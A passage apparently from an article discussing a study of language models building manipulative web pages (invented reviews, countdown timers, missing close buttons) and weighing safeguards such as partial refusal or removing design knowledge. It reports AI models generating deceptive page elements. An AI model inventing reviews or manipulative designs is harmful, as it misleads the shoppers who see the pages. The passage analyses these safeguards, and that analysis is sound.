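Refusing whole requests would do little about the patterns in that study. The participants named only ordinary business goals, and a model that refused such requests would be useless to honest shops. Refusing only the false parts would be more practical. For example, the model could build the page but leave a marked space for customer reviews instead of inventing them.

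The researchers acknowledge the objection to removing the knowledge itself, which is that helpful design also depends on it. A designer who wants people to find the "Cancel" button needs to know what attracts attention.

Removing this knowledge could also make the other safeguards less effective. GPT-4o could correct manipulative pages only because it had learned something about what makes a page manipulative, and a model that hadn't learned why a countdown hurries people would be less likely to remove one. Removing the knowledge also wouldn't restore missing close buttons and privacy links.
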